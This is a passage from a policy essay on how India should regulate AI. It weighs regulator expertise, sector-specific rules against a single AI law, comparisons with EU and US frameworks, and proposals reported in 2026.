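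More skill could even make a badly designed regulator worse. Jaitly and Shah worry about regulators that dictate how firms design their products until the whole industry's products look alike. A Reserve Bank with excellent data scientists and weak checks might begin telling every bank which model to use. If that model wrongly rejected an applicant, every bank would refuse her.

### Objections to Burman's argument

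Regulators' lack of expertise could be an argument for a single expert body. If India had only 30 people in government who could audit a model well, splitting them among six regulators would leave each with five. A single team of 30 could specialise and work wherever the risk was greatest. Burman's work on data law contains a partial answer, since he argued that an authority covering every sector would know too little about any of them. The audit of the loan model requires enough statistics to reject a sample of 50 and enough experience of lending to know why cash earners have thin records. India could have a shared team of auditors and still leave decisions about banks to the Reserve Bank. This would fit Burman's call for central coordination, but he doesn't propose it.

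Governments might also use weak capability as an excuse to delay rules that people need now. In this article Burman doesn't ask them to wait, although he did favour waiting on data protection. Some useful rules require little expertise. An official with no statistical training can check whether a bank keeps logs, lists its models and tells customers when AI has made a decision. A more expert colleague can study those logs two years later, but only if the bank has kept them. Regulators also learn by applying rules, so they might never gain the expertise they need if governments delay the rules until they have it.

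Software may also ease the shortage. With a current language model, an official could easily find out that 50 loans are too few. But the official would still have to recognise when the software was wrong, and Burman raises much the same problem about consultants.

The article's biggest weakness is its lack of a plan. Burman gives the task to "the central government" without naming a ministry, a budget or a date. This is forgivable in a short newspaper article, but his claim is hard to test because he sets no standard for judging whether the Reserve Bank has done enough.

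A rough calculation suggests that part of the problem is smaller than he implies. The institutions surveyed for the Reserve Bank's committee had 583 AI applications in use or in development, and about 80 of them were for deciding on loans. If a yearly audit of each one took two specialists a month, the Reserve Bank would need about 14 people. Even if the number of applications has since grown tenfold, it would need about 140. For comparison, Jaitly and Shah put TRAI's entire staff at about 300 and its annual spending at about 2 billion rupees.

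Finding 14 good people may still be difficult, since banks and technology companies also want to hire them. Jaitly and Shah recommend exempting regulators from ordinary government personnel rules so that they can attract technical experts. That would probably help the Reserve Bank with its loan models sooner than a programme to build skills across the whole Indian state would.

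## Sector rules or a single AI law: India, the EU and the United States

Burman does not say in any of his known texts whether India should pass a comprehensive AI law. His work suggests he would rather start with sector-specific rules, but this inference is weaker than it first looks.

### What Burman's work implies

In his 2023 article, Burman expects regulators to lead on AI, and his work on data law gives reasons for relying on existing ones. In that work, he doubted that one authority could know every sector well, wanted proof that existing regulators were inadequate before India created a new one, and was wary of copying European law. If these reasons hold for AI, India should start with the regulators it has.

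However, Burman also wanted a data law that would cover every sector, and he broadly approved of the DPDP Act, which does. He objected to giving a new regulator a very broad mandate, but not to all statutes that cross sectors. Little in his work counts against Parliament passing a single AI law and leaving the Reserve Bank to enforce it against banks. His call for central coordination doesn't settle the matter either, because it was about building skills, not writing rules.

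Mohanty and Sahu want sector regulators and ministries to lead, MeitY to set baseline requirements, and the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat to coordinate. They thank their colleague Burman for his feedback on a draft, but that does not necessarily mean he agrees with the paper.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

| | Who writes the rules | What triggers a duty | Who enforces them |
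|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The EU's legislature, in one statute | How a firm uses the system, with separate duties for general-purpose models | National authorities, and the European Commission for general-purpose models |
| US federal government | Congress and agencies, field by field | An activity that existing law covers, such as lending | The agency for that field, and the courts |
| California, New York and Illinois | State legislatures | How powerful a model is and how large its developer is | State officials |
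| India | Sector regulators and MeitY | An activity a regulator supervises, or synthetic media on a platform | Sector regulators, MeitY and the courts |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. It imposes heavy duties on high-risk uses, requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and leaves most other systems alone. Rules based on use work badly for a model that people can use for almost anything, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their developers have to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models also have to test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

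The EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Its duties on high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The EU has far more experience of this kind of regulation than India, so the delay supports Burman's view that applying the rules is harder than agreeing on them.

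The United States has no comprehensive AI law. The executive order that Burman mentioned in 2023 required federal agencies to report on AI in their fields and developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025 he signed another order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so they remain in place unless Congress or a court overrides them.

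California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same date, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. These laws apply to a small number of AI companies and do not cover an ordinary bank's loan model.

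India has relied mainly on existing law. A committee report that MeitY published in January 2025 proposed a coordinating body of ministries and regulators, a technical secretariat and a database of AI incidents. MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 proposed a similar coordinating group, with an expert committee to advise it and a safety institute to do technical work. The Guidelines are not binding. According to Mondaq's *AI regulation in India*, they do not recommend a separate AI law for now and propose targeted amendments to fill gaps in existing law.

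According to Shivangi Nadkarni, a digital trust executive at Persistent Systems, the government set up the coordinating group in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group (*Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, August 2026). The IndiaAI Safety Institute is meant to develop methods suited to India for evaluating models. It could supply some of the shared expertise Burman wanted if regulators can borrow its staff and methods, but it will do little to help the Reserve Bank if it only publishes research.

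India has binding rules on synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has created or altered to look real. They took effect on 20 February 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. Platforms must label permitted synthetic content, attach traceable metadata and use technical measures against unlawful content. They have three hours to remove content that a court or competent authority flags. A platform that fails to comply loses its exemption from liability for what users post, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. The rules don't apply to routine editing.

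### The loan model in three places

In the EU, the model used to refuse the vegetable seller would be classed as high-risk. Its developer would have to use reasonably representative data and look for gaps in it, such as the shortage of cash earners. The developer would also have to design the model to keep logs and allow human oversight. The bank would have to tell the seller that it was using the system, and she could ask for an explanation of the system's role in the refusal.

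Under the AI Act, the financial authority that already supervises the bank would normally enforce the rules. A comprehensive AI law therefore doesn't need a single AI regulator, which largely answers the worry about expertise that Burman's work raises.

In the United States, she could rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator said that lenders must do this even when they use a model too complex to explain. She might learn that the bank refused her because she had no record of a salary. But that reason could be accurate even if the model was wrong about her, and the Act does not forbid discrimination against people for earning cash.

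In India, the Reserve Bank tells lenders in new guidance to validate their models. According to Nadkarni in the July 2026 *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the June draft also covered credit information companies, which compile the borrowing records behind many credit scores. Covering them is useful because the vegetable seller's thin record may be as much their responsibility as the bank's. The Reserve Bank has also long told banks to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing. But the guidance is weaker than the EU's duties, which will be binding.

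None of these systems would require the random sample of loans that exposed the model's error in the earlier example. The EU comes closest, since the developer would at least have to look for the gap in the data. In India and the United States, and quite possibly in the EU too, a supervisor would have to think to ask for the test. For this applicant, the quality of the supervisor may matter more than which of the three systems applies.

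### India's change of course

In December 2025, MeitY still preferred to avoid a new law. Its most senior official, S. Krishnan, said the government would legislate on AI only if absolutely necessary, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations* (2025). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that a few days later, the government told the upper house of Parliament that it did not need a single cross-sector law at that stage.

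This changed within months. In April 2026, Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) reported that the new coordinating group would argue for a unified legal framework that included developers of language models. On 11 June the minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India needed a new law because AI had made the world very different from 2000, when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act. On 3 July Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). Six days later he said the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

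The hacking ability of recent models may have contributed. In early June the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to report gaps in their defences against cyber risks from the most advanced AI, Nadkarni writes, and a deputy governor confirmed that regulators were also discussing these models jointly. But neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan gave the models' hacking ability as the reason in the statements above.

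Press reports in July gave some idea of what a law might contain. Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026), a summary of an *Indian Express* report, lists several ideas:

- A consent requirement for synthetic media, aimed mainly at deepfakes.
- Limits on the autonomy of AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision, and on the data they retain.
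- Supervised trials of high-risk systems in finance and public services, designed with the Reserve Bank and SEBI.
- Rules on when AI companies are liable for what their models produce.

A Hindi report in Business Standard the same day, *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी* (Ojha, 2026), added a fifth: the law might create a broad risk framework that companies would have to follow when launching new AI services in India.

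On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he said it would come in the following weeks. It was still not out on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay. There is also no sign of a public draft bill, so it is too early to call the plan an Indian version of the AI Act. A separate AI law could be comprehensive, or it could be a short statute on deepfakes and liability.

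### The case against a comprehensive law

Mohanty and Sahu found little support for a comprehensive AI law in their 2024 interviews. None of the industry representatives supported a standalone law, most of the activists and academics opposed a comprehensive one for the time being, and lawyers were divided. Mohanty and Sahu give four reasons for thinking binding rules were premature: nobody had done a full assessment of AI's risks in India, there was no good evidence of market failure, existing laws covered many of the risks, and cheaper methods such as self-regulation might be enough.

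The European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion. The higher figure is about 0.02 per cent of the EU's yearly output, so cost is not a strong objection for the economy as a whole, though it could be a serious one for small firms. There was no comparable estimate for India.

The argument about enforcement is better. Interviewees told Mohanty and Sahu that the government lacked technical expertise and investigative powers, issued guidance late, enforced rules inconsistently and gave people few ways to complain. A new statute wouldn't fix most of these problems. But weak enforcement would hamper sector-specific rules too, so it is mainly a reason to choose rules that are easy to enforce.

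The case for self-regulation has since weakened. Mohanty and Sahu recommended it for at least six to twelve months, a period that ended in November 2025. The Reserve Bank committee's surveys, published in August 2025, showed that few financial firms using AI kept audit logs or did regular audits. Regulated firms have more reason than most to be careful, so it seems unlikely that an unregulated factory would do better voluntarily.

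### What sector rules miss

The technology lawyer Pavan Duggal and others support a dedicated AI law. A post on the Indian School of Business's blog (ISB, 2025) proposes one with risk categories, mandatory impact assessments, a right to explanation and a dedicated regulator. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) would borrow the EU's risk-based design, avoid the EU's mistakes, and hold the state to the same standard as business. These proposals are most persuasive where sector regulators have no power to act.

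General-purpose models are one such case. The Reserve Bank can make banks strengthen their defences against AI-assisted hacking, but neither it nor IRDAI nor TRAI has a general power to make a developer test whether its model can break into a bank's systems. Leaving all testing to the users is also wasteful. If 40 banks rent the same model and each spends 5 million rupees a year testing it, they spend 200 million in total, much of it on the same work. The developer could do the common part once, though each bank would still have to check how the model treats its own customers.

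India could rely partly on tests developers already run for the EU or California. This would be cheap, but those tests may not cover Indian languages or the software that Indian banks use. India would also learn only what developers publish or choose to share.

Other uses have no sector regulator. If the vegetable seller applies for a factory job and software rejects her, she may have some legal protection. Mohanty and Sahu list statutes that apply to biased hiring software, including the Code on Wages and laws that protect disabled people, transgender people and members of certain castes and tribes. But no regulator is responsible for inspecting the software, and she is unlikely to find out why it rejected her.

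The state's own use of AI is probably the most serious gap. A police force that uses facial recognition doesn't answer to a body like the Reserve Bank. Takshashila's *Artificial Intelligence through the Samaaj-Sarkaar-Bazaar Lens* identifies a conflict of interest in the state both deploying AI and writing the rules for it. A comprehensive law could cover the police, but only if it doesn't let the government exempt them.

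Finally, regulators can give firms duties that are hard to reconcile. The Reserve Bank wants banks to check whether their models treat groups of customers unfairly. To check for bias against a caste, a bank has to know or estimate its customers' caste. Once the DPDP Act's main duties apply, a bank may need consent to collect this information, and its lawyers may advise it not to ask. The EU's AI Act deals with a similar conflict by letting developers use sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. India could do the same with just a short amendment to the DPDP Act.

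Sector regulators can also fail to use the powers they have, which is IT for Change's complaint about competition authorities. A new law might help by giving a regulator a specific duty to act, but it wouldn't help much if the regulator didn't understand the technology.

### A dedicated law judged by Burman's conditions

Burman's work on data law implies four conditions for a new rule: a specific harm, a gap in existing remedies, benefits that exceed costs, and a competent and accountable enforcer. Applying them to an AI law extends his reasoning, and he has not expressed this view himself. The ideas reported in July meet these conditions to very different degrees, so it makes more sense to judge each one separately than to judge "an AI law" as a whole.

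The rule on liability is the strongest. The government told Parliament in July that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary, and so may be exempt from liability, depends on what the service does. Outlook India's *India's AI Legal Crisis* points out that the February rules don't settle how the law should classify AI companies. If a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for a real shopkeeper and she loses customers, the harm is specific, but she can't be sure whom to sue. Parliament could settle who is liable without creating a new regulator, and courts could apply the rule. The main drawback is that companies might make their chatbots refuse harmless questions about real people.

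The case for a new law on deepfakes is more mixed. The harm is plain, but existing law already prohibits much of it. Mohanty and Sahu list provisions on impersonation, obscene material and damage to reputation. Nadkarni reports that in August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of a government minister and his family, and asked why victims had to go to court over clearly abusive material. That suggests the remedies are slow, which is a particular problem for victims who can't afford a lawyer. A faster complaints procedure would address this more directly than a general requirement of consent, which might also restrict satire.

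General limits on the autonomy of AI agents would probably fail, because they would restrict many useful services to prevent harms that depend on what an agent has access to. An agent that compares train fares can be as autonomous as one that transfers a company's money, but the second can do far more damage. The Reserve Bank could require human approval for large transfers, while comparing train fares needs no similar rule.

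A broad risk framework for all new AI services would be the worst option, especially if companies needed an official's approval before launching. India briefly tried something like this in March 2024, when an advisory told companies to get government permission before deploying certain AI models. The government withdrew it after sharp criticism, as Mohanty and Sahu recount. The rule resembled the licensing system that Burman criticised in his work on non-personal data, and few officials could have judged the applications well.

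Mandatory testing of the most powerful models is easier to justify than most of the ideas reported in July, which did not include it. The harm could be very large, sector regulators can't regulate the developers, and only a few companies would have to pay for the testing. It passes the test for regulation if evidence such as a model breaking into test networks is enough to show a "concrete" problem. The safety institute would need enough skilled people to check the results, though far fewer than it would need to inspect every AI system in India.

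The last condition may be the hardest for the government to accept. CMS notes that MeitY both makes AI policy and enforces the law, and the DPDP Act lets the government exempt its own agencies. An AI law with the same arrangement would give a vegetable seller some protection from a bank's model but perhaps none from a welfare office that used similar software to stop her food ration.
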